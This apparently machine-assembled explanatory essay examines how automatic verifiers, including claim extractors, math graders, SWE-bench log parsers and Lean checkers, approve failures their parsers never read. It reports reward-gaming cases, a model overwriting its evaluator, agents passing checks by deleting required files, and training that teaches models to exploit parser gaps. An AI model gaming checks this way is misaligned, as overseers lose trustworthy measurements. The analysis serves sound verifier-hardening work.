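# How sound checks pass content that their parsers fail to extract

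## How can a correct check approve something it should reject?

An automatic verifier is a program that reads an output, such as an essay, a mathematical answer or a software patch, and returns a verdict or a score. Developers use verifiers to grade AI models, to decide whether a new version of a program may ship, and to supply the reward in model training. Most verifiers work in two steps: a parser extracts the parts of the output that matter, and a check tests them. If the parser misses something that breaks a rule, the check never receives it, so the verifier can approve the output even though the check itself is correct.

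Fact-checking of long answers is one example. In a common method, popularized by a system named FActScore, a language model splits an answer into short factual claims, and a language model then tests each claim against a source of knowledge. The score is the share of claims that pass. Even if every test is correct, a false sentence that was never extracted as a claim does not lower the score.

Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025), in *MedScore*, ran systems of this kind on 300 chatbot answers to patients' questions. The chatbot had expanded real doctors' replies, so the researchers assumed that every answer held at least one claim worth checking. One extractor, VeriScore, returned no claims for 44 of the 300 answers (14.67%). Medical advice is hard to split into claims because much of it consists of suggestions, conditions and commands. Developers had tested most earlier systems on biographies,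 where a typical sentence states one fact about one person.

### From output to verdict

A mathematics grader starts with the model's written working and answer. The extraction step searches this text for the final answer, usually by looking for a marker that the instructions require. Normalisation then puts the answer into a standard form, so that "1/2" and "0.5" count as equal, and the check compares the result with a reference answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes answer checkers in the same terms. Software tests also need extraction. In SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, a parser picks the test results out of a log.

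Two further steps get less attention. Aggregation combines the results when there are several. A fact-checker averages them, while a test suite usually passes only if every test passes. The verifier also needs a default verdict for when extraction finds nothing. Programmers do not always choose this default; sometimes it follows from how they wrote the aggregation.

When answer matching fails to extract an answer, it normally rejects by default. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests for language models, describes a scorer that used a pattern search to find the letter of the chosen answer. When the search found no letter, it returned an empty value, which the scorer compared with the correct letter and marked wrong. One model, Foundation-Sec, produced no text on 490 of 500 questions because of a fault in the prompt template. It scored 1.0%, against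 a median of 91.9% for comparable models. That score is almost no evidence of what the model knows, but it is low enough to make someone investigate.

A single verifier can contain several extraction steps with different defaults. In the MedScore experiments, a program searched the testing model's reply for the word "True" or "False" and counted a reply with neither as False, which is a rejection. But Huang and colleagues left answers that yielded no claims out of the average, so the 44 answers that VeriScore could not split had no effect on its factuality score. In a separate test on health answers from Yahoo, they measured the percentage of each extractor's claims that were verifiable, first without and then with a penalty for checkable answers that yielded no claims. The penalty alone lowered the figure for a variant of VeriScore from 82.20% to 47.48%.

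### The vacuous pass

Write E(y) for the set of items that the extraction step finds in an output y, and C for the check. A verifier that demands a clean result on every item computes

V(y) = "every x in E(y) passes C".

This statement is false only if some x in E(y) fails C. When E(y) is empty, no such x exists, so V(y) is true whatever C tests and whatever y contains. Logicians call such a statement vacuously true. A vacuous pass is an approval that a verifier gives because it extracted nothing relevant that could fail a test. In most programming languages, a function that tests whether all members of a list meet a condition likewise returns "true" for an empty list.

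The designer intended a different verdict, "every x in R(y) passes C", where R(y) is everything in the output that the rule covers. V(y) can be true while the intended verdict is false if a violation lies in R(y) but outside E(y). Proving that C is correct does not help, because the proof does not cover what gets into E(y).

Removing an item from E(y) can remove a counterexample but cannot create one. Missed content can therefore cause a false accept (approving an output that should fail) but never a false reject (rejecting an output that should pass). The reverse holds for answer matching, where the verifier needs some x in E(y) that matches the reference. An empty set contains no match, so a miss on its own can cause only a false reject. The danger of a parser gap thus depends on whether the verifier searches for evidence of failure or evidence of success.

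*Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes a vacuous pass in a production release pipeline. A gate ran a set of specifications against stored sensor data and was supposed to block the release if any failed. One database had not been initialised in the test environment, so every specification that used it raised an error, and the gate's code dropped those cases before counting violations. One part of the gate ran neither of its two checks, counted zero violations and passed. Another ran six of its eight and also passed. The builds kept passing for about two weeks. The only outward sign was a run time of 48 seconds, short because much of the work had been skipped.

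The same thing can happen without a crash. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) examined 113 clauses that deny certain requests for access to data. A clause passed the soundness check if it covered no request that the system should grant. Twelve of the clauses covered no requests at all, so they passed. One of them came from a rule about registered private receivers, but all 16 private receivers in the system were unregistered. Three people had independently and faithfully translated that rule into code, and all three versions covered no requests. The study also tried using everyday names in clauses instead of the system's identifiers. This produced six clauses, all of which covered no requests and were certified sound.

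A parser can cause a wrong approval even when it extracts some of the content. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a checker for invented legal citations that approved one. The checker built its search pattern from the same reference list that it used for validation. A made-up case from a law reporter outside the list did not fit the pattern, so the checker never examined it. The authors also went through 57 automated agent tasks from a catalogue they had already reviewed and shipped, and found 47 checks that could pass when the thing they were meant to check was missing. With such a check, an agent can finish its task by deleting the file it was supposed to produce. The authors warn that the count of 47 describes only their own checks.

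### Failing open and failing closed

A verifier fails open if it approves an input it cannot fully read, and fails closed if it rejects that input. The terms come from computer security. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, defines failing open more broadly, as falling back after an error to a state that is less secure than the alternatives. According to the entry, designers usually do this to keep the product working and to limit administration and support costs.

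In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder made the standard argument against approving by default, in a passage that Levchenko (2017) reprints in the lecture slides *Principles*. They advised designers to refuse access unless it is permitted, rather than grant it unless there are grounds for exclusion, because people discover the two designs' mistakes differently. A mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to shut out someone who should get in, and that person complains. A mistake in a mechanism that excludes tends to let someone in, and in normal use nobody may notice. A verifier that approves everything in which it finds no violation is the second kind of mechanism. Jeon's gate passed unread cases for two weeks, whereas Foundation-Sec's 1% was noticed at once.

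The simplest way to make a check fail closed is to require at least one item. The access-control study added that test, which took no extra work because the program already listed the requests each clause covered. *When Does a Cross-Device Run Justify PASS?* (2026), which designs a verifier for test runs across several devices, states the same rule: "An empty set or unknown applicability cannot justify PASS." Its verifier gives unclear cases their own label, distinct from pass and fail.

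Such a rule catches only cases where nothing ran. It would have stopped the part of Jeon's gate that ran neither of its two checks, but not the part that ran six of eight. Jeon's repair compared the number of cases that had run with the number the specifications implied, and added a third verdict, "unable to determine", which blocks the release. That comparison was possible because the specifications effectively listed everything the gate had to test. An essay comes with no such list, so a fact-checker that has found 15 claims has no simple way to establish that there were 20.

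### What missed claims do to a score

Suppose a text contains 20 claims, 4 of them false, and the parser extracts only 15, 1 of them false. The check tests all 15 without error, and the verifier reports an accuracy of 14/15, or 93.3%. A developer who accepts texts above 90% would accept this one, although its true accuracy is 16/20, or 80%.

Extraction recall is the share of the relevant content that the extraction step finds, here 15/20 or 75%. That figure alone does not explain the inflated score. The parser found 14 of the 16 true claims (87.5%) but only 1 of the 4 false ones (25%). Had it missed a quarter of each, it would have found 12 true claims and 3 false ones and reported 12/15, which is 80% and correct. In general, let f be the share of claims that are false, and let a and b be the extraction recall on true and on false claims. Then

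reported accuracy = (1 − f)a / ((1 − f)a + fb),

and this equals the true accuracy, 1 − f, only if a = b (leaving aside texts in which every claim is true or every claim is false). An average is safe from misses that fall evenly. It goes wrong when the parser has more trouble with false claims than with true ones, or the reverse.

The medical results in *MedScore* suggest that an extractor can raise a score by omitting claims that are more likely to fail. With GPT-4o checking the claims, the medical answers scored 81.94% on VeriScore's claims, which averaged 3.87 per answer, and 70.47% on claims from MedScore's own extractor, which averaged 13.62. Huang and colleagues attribute VeriScore's higher scores to the smaller denominator that comes with fewer claims. But omitting claims shrinks the numerator too. If two extractors produce claims of similar quality, as they say these two do, the score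 rises only if the omitted claims failed more often than the rest. On the Yahoo answers, VeriScore again found far fewer claims but gave a lower score, 77.98% against 81.66%.

Measured recall can be very high. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors compared 15 responses by hand with the 410 claims that a language model had extracted from them. They found 3 claims missing, a recall of about 99.3%. But the responses were biographies and texts on science and geography, which are much easier material than advice to patients, and 15 responses are too few to rule out that the extractor regularly drops some form of sentence.

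Terminology in this area is not settled. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) uses "coverage" for a measure close to extraction recall, but "factual recall" in *Beyond Precision* (2026) is the share of the facts a good answer should contain that appear in the answer, so it measures the writer's omissions as well as the parser's. Counting claims cannot replace either measure. In *VeriFact* (2025), one extractor found 24.2 facts per response and another found 32.3, but the higher count could reflect better recall or more duplicates. FActScore found 28.60 claims per medical answer, twice as many as the *MedScore* extractor, but annotators who checked three of the answers by hand judged 81.3% of the claims FActScore extracted from them defective.

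A verifier that rejects on a single violation seems much better protected than one that averages, since a false accept then requires the parser to miss every violation in the output. Suppose there are k violations and the parser finds each with probability r. If the misses are independent, the chance that it misses all of them is

(1 − r)^k.

At r = 0.9 and k = 3 that is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

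Independence is a strong assumption, because whether a parser misses a violation depends on how the violation is written. Suppose 90% recall means that the parser can read nine out of ten forms of writing, and one author wrote all three violations in the same form. The parser then finds all three or none, so the chance of missing them all is 10%, a hundred times the earlier figure. Adding more violations in the same form does not lower that chance. If the output is in the form the parser cannot read, the chance is 100%.

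Some indirect evidence suggests that verifier errors cluster. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of mathematics graders in which the grading errors on eight answers to the same question had an intraclass correlation of 0.53, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means all eight answers are graded wrongly together. The question's difficulty may explain part of this correlation. The study also compared separate answers, whereas the calculation above concerns several violations within one answer.

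### Wrong references, weak checks and tampering

False accepts have other causes, and the survey by Gupta and Joshi offers a way to sort them. It covers reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program called a verifier scores a model's outputs and the model is adjusted to score higher. The model in training, called the policy, typically writes a group of answers to one question, and the verifier gives each answer 0 or 1. Training then makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely, including false accepts.

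In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) list imperfect answer extraction among the things that can distort such rewards. They also found that only 60.3% of the mathematics problems in their exam data had a single-term numerical answer that simple rules can verify. For the rest, developers often use a judge model, a language model that grades another model's output. A judge can handle prose that a pattern search can't parse, but a program still has to extract the verdict from the judge's reply.

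Gupta and Joshi identify four points at which errors enter this process.

| Point of entry | What goes wrong | Example from the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | The answer key is wrong or incomplete | Wrong references affect 11% of solutions in HumanEval, a programming benchmark |
| Extraction and configuration | The check receives the wrong content, or none | Answer extraction alone can shift scores on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, by up to 10 points |
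| Check | The tests or the judge accept bad work | With 80 times as many tests, measured success on HumanEval fell by as much as 28.9% |
| Access | The policy can alter the verifier or its surroundings | A small model that could overwrite its evaluator did so in 99.9% of attempts and solved 1.2% of the problems |

Missed content belongs in the extraction row. Most of the answer-checker errors reported in the survey are false rejects, as expected of verifiers that look for a match.

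A developer can separate an extraction failure from a wrong reference or a weak check by passing the missed content directly to the check. If the check rejects it, the extraction step was at fault. Otherwise, better extraction would not have changed the result. Jeon's pipeline had both an extraction failure and a weak check. After the repair every case ran, but separate work on the same specifications found a detector that cleared its threshold by 0.000177 percentage points, and only because of a rounding artefact. The gate had parsed that case in full, but its test was too weak to distinguish a detector that barely worked from a sound one.

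Tampering is, in principle, easier to distinguish from an extraction failure, because it changes the verifier or the files around it, which an extraction failure leaves intact. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe a related fault that they call self-attestation, in which the content is present and the check is strict, but the party under test supplied the value that the check relies on. Requiring the content to be present does not help, since nothing is missing. The remedy is to take the value from a source that the party cannot control.

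Many of these failures are examples of a broader concept in computer security, the parser differential, in which two programs read the same input differently. For example, a filter in front of a web server may approve a request that the server then interprets in another way. Missed content creates the same situation whenever the extraction step reads an output differently from the person or program that uses it.

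## How much do extraction steps miss, and does a miss cause a rejection or a pass?

A miss leads an answer matcher to reject and a search for violations to approve, so two verifiers with equally poor parsers can make opposite mistakes. Suppose each parser finds 90% of what it should, and each check is perfect. A mathematics grader then rejects about 10% of correct solutions, while a verifier that scans texts for false statements approves about 10% of the texts that contain a single one. (The grader can still accept a wrong solution if its parser picks up the wrong string and that string happens to match the reference, but that is a mistaken extraction, not a miss.)

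Missed violations are also harder to measure than false rejects. To count false rejects, a researcher can run a verifier on answers known to be correct and count the rejections, and a computer can do this hundreds of thousands of times. Counting missed violations requires someone to know everything the parser should have found, which for a long text usually means reading it. So there is a lot of data on false rejects, while some studies of missed claims cover a few dozen texts or fewer.

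### Correct answers that mathematics verifiers reject

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, ran a low-effort audit of four mathematics verifiers. The AI company Hugging Face had earlier reported that one evaluation program accepted only about 94% of its own reference answers, and attributed the rejections to trouble with LaTeX, the typesetting language in which models usually write mathematics. Xin wanted to know which forms of answer were being rejected.

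Xin applied 43 transformations to reference answers and had a verifier compare each result with the original. Some transformations, such as adding a space or writing a fraction in unreduced form, kept the value the same, so a rejection was wrong by construction and no person had to judge it. Some put the answer inside a wrapper, such as a sentence, that a verifier may or may not be meant to handle. Others changed the value, so any acceptance was a proven false accept. The tests used 4,990 reference answers and produced 307,420 verdicts. Xin created 2,000 of the reference answers, mainly because sets and intervals are very rare in existing collections.

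The acceptance rates below are based on 114,055 of those verdicts, covering only equivalent rewrites of the types each verifier is supposed to handle. Math-Verify is Hugging Face's library for comparing mathematical answers.

| Verifier | Equivalent answers accepted | Inputs that received a verdict | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math project | 95.2% | 100% | Whitespace and punctuation (50.3% of failures) |
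| Cascade of text, numerical and symbolic comparison | 87.3% | 87.3% | Unreduced fractions (52.0%) |
| Math-Verify, default LaTeX setting | 79.9% | 100% | Whitespace and punctuation (93.0%) |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 53.8% | 100% | Whitespace and punctuation (74.1%) |

The last two rows use the same library with different settings, and they gave different results on 49.9% of the equivalent pairs. A model's benchmark score therefore depends on a setting that papers almost never report, according to Xin.

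Many of the failures were trivial. For example, Math-Verify rejected, under both settings, a simple fraction followed by a full stop. Xin concludes that the losses come mostly from poor text clean-up rather than difficult mathematical grammar, so they should be easy to repair.

However, the 93.0% partly reflects the mix of inputs Xin tested. Whitespace and punctuation variants made up about half of the inputs behind the default setting's score (15,704 of 31,266). Math-Verify rejected 37.2% of these variants and 37.5% of the 634 rewritten sets. If the test had included as many sets as whitespace and punctuation variants, sets would have caused about as many failures. Xin's advice about what to repair first is probably still right, because set and interval notation appears in only 0.1% of the answers in the existing collections, whereas any answer can end with a full stop.

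The ranking of the verifiers is less certain than the spread in their acceptance rates. Without the made-up answers, the rates ranged from 57.5% to 88.3%, and the cascade moved slightly ahead of the text normaliser.

Much of this concerns normalisation, but the wrapper tests come closer to extraction itself. One test put the answer in a box, the marker that many mathematics prompts require. Of 19,952 boxed answers, Math-Verify accepted 75.1% in its default setting and 8.0% in the other, and the text normaliser accepted none. Another test put the words "The answer is" before the answer. Of 9,980 of these, Math-Verify accepted 39.6% in its default setting and 28.2% in the other, and the text normaliser accepted 48.9%.

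Xin reasonably does not count these rejections as defects, since the programs are designed only to compare bare answers. But a developer who uses one without adding an extraction step will still have correct answers rejected when they appear inside a sentence.

These figures are not error rates for real models, whose outputs do not contain the 43 rewrites in equal proportion. Cai and others reported a wrongful rejection rate near 38% for real model outputs. Xin cites that rate and calls the audit's own results a lower bound on it, but this can't hold for every verifier, since Math-Verify's plain setting rejected 46.2% of equivalent answers. Both studies show that wrongful rejection rates can be high, and Yuzhen Huang and others, whom Xin also cites, likewise trace the errors of rule-based checkers to brittle parsing.

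The audit also found false accepts that extraction did not cause. When Xin changed whole-number answers by one, three verifiers rejected every altered answer, but the cascade accepted 16.0% of the 1,287 it judged. Its parser read both numbers correctly, but its numerical comparison allowed a difference proportional to the size of the reference, so an error of one fell within the tolerance for large enough numbers. The cascade accepted all the altered answers above that size and none below it.

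### When a verifier returns no verdict

The cascade returned a verdict on 87.3% of equivalent answers and accepted every one it judged. All its failures were parsing errors that stopped the program. It returned no verdict on any of the 2,062 unreduced fractions or the 634 sets.

Verdict coverage is the share of inputs on which a verifier returns any verdict, as opposed to crashing or timing out:

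verdict coverage = (acceptances + rejections) / all inputs.

Without this figure, crashes can distort an audit in either direction. Suppose an auditor submits 100 wrong answers and the verifier crashes on all of them. If the auditor counts crashes as rejections, the verifier appears to have caught them all, though it checked none. Xin therefore left such results blank instead of recording a false-accept rate of zero. But if the auditor excludes crashes from the count, the cascade's acceptance rate for equivalent answers rises to 100%, which hides that one input in eight got no verdict.

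When an answer matcher crashes on a correct answer, the result is normally a false reject. For a verifier that looks for violations, the result depends on how the surrounding system treats a missing verdict. *Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this matters for scanners that look for malicious code in AI model files. Some common file formats can run code as soon as a user loads the file, so model-sharing websites scan uploads first. The test set held 135 labelled groups of files, 70 malicious and 65 harmless.

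The scanner ModelScan made no errors on the 67 groups it judged, so it scored perfectly on the usual measures of accuracy, which ignore missing verdicts. It reached no verdict on the other 68 groups, 48 of which were malicious. Lan and colleagues recorded these as incomplete scans, not approvals. But a website that blocked only the files ModelScan flagged would have admitted all 48 and stopped 22 of the 70 malicious groups, or 31%.

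ModelScan also reached verdicts less often on malicious files, judging 31% of the malicious groups and 69% of the harmless ones. The same kind of imbalance inflates a fact-checking score when a parser fails more often on false claims than on true ones. The researchers built all the files for the test, so these proportions do not apply to files that people actually share.

High verdict coverage does not by itself make a scanner accurate. A second scanner, ModelAudit, judged all 135 groups and flagged all 70 malicious ones, but it also flagged 60 of the 65 harmless ones, which is only slightly better than flagging every file. Lan and colleagues point out that the harmless files it flagged did contain constructs capable of running code, and a cautious site might want to know about them.

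### How factuality scorers find claims

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) designed VeriScore, the scorer that extracted no claims from some of the medical answers described earlier. For each sentence in an answer, a language model receives the sentence along with up to three sentences before it and one after. The model lists the claims in the sentence, replacing pronouns with names so that each claim makes sense alone. VeriScore then searches Google for each claim and collects up to ten results, and a language model labels the claim as supported or unsupported.

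The final score depends on more than the share of supported claims. Let C be the number of claims extracted from an answer, S the number supported, and K the median number of claims that the scorer extracts per answer in that subject. VeriScore combines S/C, which measures accuracy, with S/K, which measures how much the answer offers compared with a typical one. It takes their harmonic mean, a type of average that stays low if either number is low. As long as S is no greater than K, this simplifies to

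score = 2S / (C + K).

If no claim is supported, the score is zero. An empty extraction therefore fails under this formula.

The formula protects against a parser that finds nothing, but the score still rises when a parser misses only false claims. Suppose K is 20 and an answer contains 20 true claims and 5 false ones. If the parser finds all 25, the score is 40/45, or 88.9%. If it misses five of the true claims, the score falls to 30/40, or 75%. If it misses the five false claims instead, the score rises to 40/40, or 100%.

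VeriScore's main novelty was its rule about what to extract. Song and colleagues told its extractor to take only verifiable claims, meaning claims about a single event or state that a reliable outside source could confirm, and to skip opinions, advice and hypotheticals. FActScore and SAFE, another scorer that uses web searches, try to extract every statement, whether or not anyone could check it. SAFE extracted "3.2 is a number" from one text and a remark about what somebody's grandfather had built from another. A web search cannot support a private anecdote, so a writer can lose credit for including one.

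Three annotators then compared the claim lists from VeriScore and SAFE on 120 texts, and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements. This is good evidence that the new rule removed noise, but weaker evidence about omissions, because each judgement covered both how much verifiable content a list included and how little unverifiable content. A short, clean list could therefore beat a long, messy one that contained more of the facts.

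A filter that runs after extraction can also omit claims. SAFE, for example, discards claims it classifies as irrelevant to the question. When Song and colleagues ran it on five texts, this step removed 11% of 211 claims, and 58% of those removed were relevant. About 13 relevant claims that the parser had found therefore never reached the check, which has the same effect on the final verdict as if the parser had missed them.

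### What the extractors leave out

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* shows the drawback of a verifiable-only rule. Its two authors, both at Microsoft, also built an extractor named Claimify. Three annotators, one of them an author, marked which of the 6,490 sentences in 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot contained a factual claim. The final comparison used 5,900 sentences, 63% of which contained one.

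A sentence can contain several facts, and an extractor that finds one of them still gets credit for the sentence. So a language model also broke each sentence into pieces of information, identified which were verifiable, and checked whether the extracted claims covered them. This finer measure includes only the 81% of sentences where the model and the annotators agreed on whether there was anything to check. Every extractor ran on GPT-4o. In the table, DnD is a method that splits a sentence and adds missing context in one step.

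| Extractor | Factual sentences with at least one claim extracted | Verifiable pieces of information covered | Non-factual sentences correctly left alone | Total claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DnD | 99.6% | 92.2% | 2.7% | 29,036 |
| SAFE | 99.5% | 87.4% | 6.5% | 24,185 |
| Claimify | 93.9% | 87.6% | 88.3% | 12,533 |
| VeriScore | 67.8% | 56.1% | 97.9% | 7,475 |

VeriScore almost never extracted a claim from a sentence that had none, but it extracted nothing from about a third of the factual sentences and missed 44% of the verifiable information. SAFE and DnD missed much less, but they treated nearly everything as checkable, including sentences with no facts. Claimify covered as much verifiable information as SAFE with about half as many claims, which suggests that developers don't have to accept such a severe trade-off.

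The comparison favours Claimify in one way. When Claimify cannot resolve an ambiguous sentence from its context, it drops the whole sentence, even if part of it is clear. The authors excluded these sentences from the scoring, so any claims Claimify missed there do not count against it. The effect is probably small, since most of the 590 excluded sentences were fragments, introductions to lists or references. The coverage figures may also be slightly high for all four extractors. The authors reviewed 806 of the model's judgements and disagreed with 25, and in 24 of those the model had marked information as covered when the claims did not contain it.

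*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports higher figures for VeriScore on different material. The study took 5,020 sentences from 380 model responses, choosing sentences that each contained a claim human annotators considered verifiable, and counted how many received a verdict. With GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model, SAFE gave verdicts on 98% to 99% of the sentences in each of five general collections. VeriScore gave verdicts on 92% in biographies but only 77% in answers to experts' questions, and on 69% and 67% in two further benchmarks of scientific text. A program matched claims to sentences by similarity of meaning, so a sentence could count as missed if its claims scored below the program's threshold.

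Wang and colleagues also measured whether the verdicts were right. SAFE's balanced accuracy was between 53% and 59% in the general collections, compared with 68% to 70% for VeriScore and 50% for guessing. Part of the difference may arise because an extractor that takes everything produces many claims that no search can support, and in this test a single unsupported claim marked its whole sentence as unsupported. Extracting more reduces the risk of a false accept, but it can cause enough false rejects to make the verdicts little better than guessing.

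Even a parser that tries to extract everything can miss the connections between statements. For *VeriFact*, four annotators reviewed 451 facts that SAFE had extracted from chatbot answers to ordinary users' prompts. They found an average of 1.24 missing relations of time, cause or condition per response, compared with 24.5 extracted facts. These omissions are relatively few, but they can easily let errors through. If an answer says that one event caused another, when both happened but were unrelated, the parser extracts the two events and the check correctly confirms both, but nothing tests the false causal claim.

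The annotators also judged 12.68% of the extracted facts incomplete, and about half of those had lost a condition. One answer said that the price of gold could drop by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared. SAFE extracted the drop without the "if". The check then evaluates a claim that the writer never made, which can cause either a wrong rejection or a wrong pass.

Speeding up extraction causes further omissions. VeriScore needs about 60 model calls and searches to check a typical response, which takes around 100 seconds. In *VERIFASTSCORE*, Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, VeriFastScore, on VeriScore's outputs to extract and check all the claims in one pass, making the process 6.6 times faster. When it searched for evidence as it does in normal use, VeriFastScore missed 15% of the claims that VeriScore had found. VeriScore's list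 was the answer key, so the 15% excludes any claims that both systems missed.

The first author therefore also read a sample by hand, 401 claims from 21 responses. VeriFastScore had fabricated none of the claims, but it had left some out in six of the responses (about 29%). Most of these omissions were minor, with fewer than four claims missing. In three of the six, though, it had extracted claims only from the last few sentences and skipped the facts before them. Three responses are far too few to estimate a rate, but they show that misses can cluster by position, so several errors early in an answer may all go unchecked. This would be hard to notice from the scorer's output, because the claims it did list were genuine and it labeled most of them correctly.

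Larger general-purpose models did not necessarily do better at extracting and verifying claims together. As a baseline, Rajendhran and colleagues gave GPT-4o this task with three worked examples, and it extracted no claims in about 29% of cases. They attributed these failures to the difficulty of doing both at once. This 29% is separate from the hand-checked figure, which happens to be the same.

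These results show that claim extractors miss a good deal, especially outside biographies, but not how far the misses inflate scores. That depends on whether a parser misses false claims more often than true ones, and none of the figures above separates the two. Claimify's annotators recorded whether a sentence could be checked, not whether it was true. Wang and colleagues had truth labels, but their coverage figures combine true and false sentences. A researcher with such labels could make the comparison with little extra work.

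### Existing answers and answers written for a score

All these audits examined existing answers or answers that a program had rewritten according to fixed rules. Nothing rewarded exploiting gaps in the parser, so the audits measured accidental misses. Training, by contrast, makes any kind of output that scores well more common. A sentence form the parser cannot read might appear once in a thousand ordinary answers and still become common during training if it received a better score.

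Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, saw this shift in outputs when they used factuality scores as a training reward. Models learned to write much shorter and less detailed answers, because one safe fact gets the same accuracy score as fifty correct ones. When the reward also counted correct facts, models could still raise their score by adding facts that didn't help answer the question. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes was replied that he was an immigration attorney, then added a long series of correct facts about immigration law.

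The scorer could extract these models' claims, and the claims were true, so the models were not exploiting missed content. But the reward did not measure everything that makes an answer useful. The results still matter for the audits because they show that training can change the kind of text a scorer receives. An omission rate measured on 21 or 396 existing answers applies to text like those answers. It may be much too low for a model that has had thousands of chances in training to learn which sentences the parser skips.

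## How did test and proof checkers approve failures they had not read?

Software tests and proof checkers have both approved failures that they had not read, even though they look safer than the fact-checking of long answers. A test suite has a known set of tests, and a proof checker examines every step of a proof. But in SWE-bench, the benchmark of software repairs mentioned earlier, a parser misread the log of test results. In Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, some unfinished proofs never reached the part of the system that checks them.

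### How SWE-bench reads its test results

SWE-bench takes its tasks from 12 popular Python projects. An AI agent receives a project's code and a description of a problem, then writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). To succeed, the patch must pass every test on two lists. Tests on the FAIL_TO_PASS list fail on the original code and pass once the human developers' fix is in place, so they show whether the agent solved the problem. Tests on the PASS_TO_PASS list pass both before and after that fix, so they show whether the agent broke something else.

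Running the tests produces a log, a text file that mixes test names and results with other messages. Each project has its own parser, which extracts the names and results using regular expressions, or patterns for matching text. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that these parsers average only 23 lines of code and often misread the logs.

One of Yu and colleagues' examples comes from Django, a tool for building websites. A test printed its name on one line of the log, then a short description and the word "ok" on the next. The parser looked for lines ending in "ok" and took whatever came before as the test's name, so the description "Regression for #9362" went onto the PASS_TO_PASS list instead of the name. In another Django task, the parser misread 55 tests on its PASS_TO_PASS list. Yu and colleagues wrote a better parser that checks whether the text before "ok" has the form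 of a test name. If it doesn't, the parser searches back through earlier lines until it finds one that does.

A wrong test name is often harmless, because the same parser reads the log for each agent's patch and produces the same wrong name, so the two match. But if the parser missed a test when SWE-bench's creators drew up the list of required tests, no patch has to pass that test. If two tests share a description and the parser stores one result per name, a pass for the second can also overwrite a failure of the first. Yu and colleagues count the wrong patches that passed, but they do not trace each one to a particular parsing error.

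A list of required tests normally protects against missed content, as in Jeon's repaired release gate, but SWE-bench's list already contained the parser's mistakes. The problem is likely to grow as benchmarks add programming languages, because each testing tool can format its log differently and may need its own hand-written parser.

### What the repaired parser changed

Yu and colleagues re-examined patches from agents on the December 2024 leaderboards, using two subsets of SWE-bench. SWE-bench Lite has 300 fairly self-contained tasks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, chosen after 93 professional developers screened the benchmark for unclear descriptions and unfair tests. The researchers repaired the parser and, separately, used a language model to write extra tests.

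| | SWE-bench Lite | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks whose test lists changed with the repaired parser | 164 of 300 | 271 of 500 |
| Wrongly passed patches caught by the repaired parser | 64 | 79 |
| Wrongly passed patches caught by the extra tests | 170 | 92 |
| Total caught by the two methods | 176 | 169 |

If the totals count each patch once, 58 patches failed under both methods on Lite (64 + 170 − 176), but only 2 did on Verified (79 + 92 − 169). Without the parser repair, better tests would therefore have missed 6 of the 176 wrong patches on Lite and 77 of the 169, nearly half, on Verified. Yu and colleagues do not explain the difference.

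Professional developers screened the tests and the task descriptions but not the program that read the results, so their screening did not prevent this.

The repaired parser caught 64 of the roughly 3,450 accepted patches on the Lite leaderboard, or just under 2%, with the total estimated from the 44 agents' published scores. Small corrections can still change the order of closely matched agents. On Verified, Amazon's agent had led an agent named devlo by 55.0% to 54.2%, but they tied at 53.6% after both corrections. The study re-examined only patches that had passed, so it could not find correct patches that the parser had wrongly failed.

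These false accepts were probably accidents. The agents came from many developers, and nothing in the study suggests that any of them had learned to exploit the parser. A careless patch can by chance break a test that the parser misreads, just as it can break any other test.

If a model had been trained with this parser supplying the reward, it would be harder to tell whether its failures were ordinary mistakes or an adaptation to the parser. One way to find out would be to compare tests that the parser reads correctly with similar tests that it misses. A model making ordinary mistakes should break both kinds at about the same rate. A model that had adapted to the parser would break the missed tests increasingly often during training, while breaking the others less often.

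### What Lean's kernel certifies

Lean's front end reads the author's text, carries out commands such as "simplify this expression", and builds a complete formal proof from the results. The kernel, a small program, then checks that proof against the rules of logic. If the proof is valid, Lean adds the theorem to its record of established results. The kernel checks every proof the front end produces, so users don't have to trust the front end, which is large and complicated.

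The kernel certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement but, as *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) points out, not that the statement matches the intended problem. A person or a language model must first translate the problem into Lean, and this translation can lose content much as a parser does. For example, one Olympiad problem asks solvers to prove an inequality and find when its two sides are equal. Several versions of miniF2F, a widely used Lean benchmark, include only the inequality, so a correct proof can earn full credit without addressing the equality cases.

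A bad translation can also make a statement vacuously true. An early version of one problem in CombiBench, a benchmark of combinatorics problems, contained assumptions that contradicted each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a trivial proof was enough. The kernel correctly accepted it because the formal statement was true.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems, many of them duplicates. The checks found 398 provable defects, such as false statements or assumptions that could never hold. Such defects can lower scores as well as raise them. Two models solved none of 20 problems that were impossible to prove as written. After the researchers corrected the statements, one model solved three and the other solved two.

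### An unfinished proof that produced no warning

Mathematicians often write a proof in stages, so Lean has a placeholder, "sorry", for a missing step. Lean accepts a proof that contains "sorry" but normally prints a warning that the theorem depends on it. An automatic checker must therefore tell finished proofs from unfinished ones, and it can easily do this by looking for the warning.

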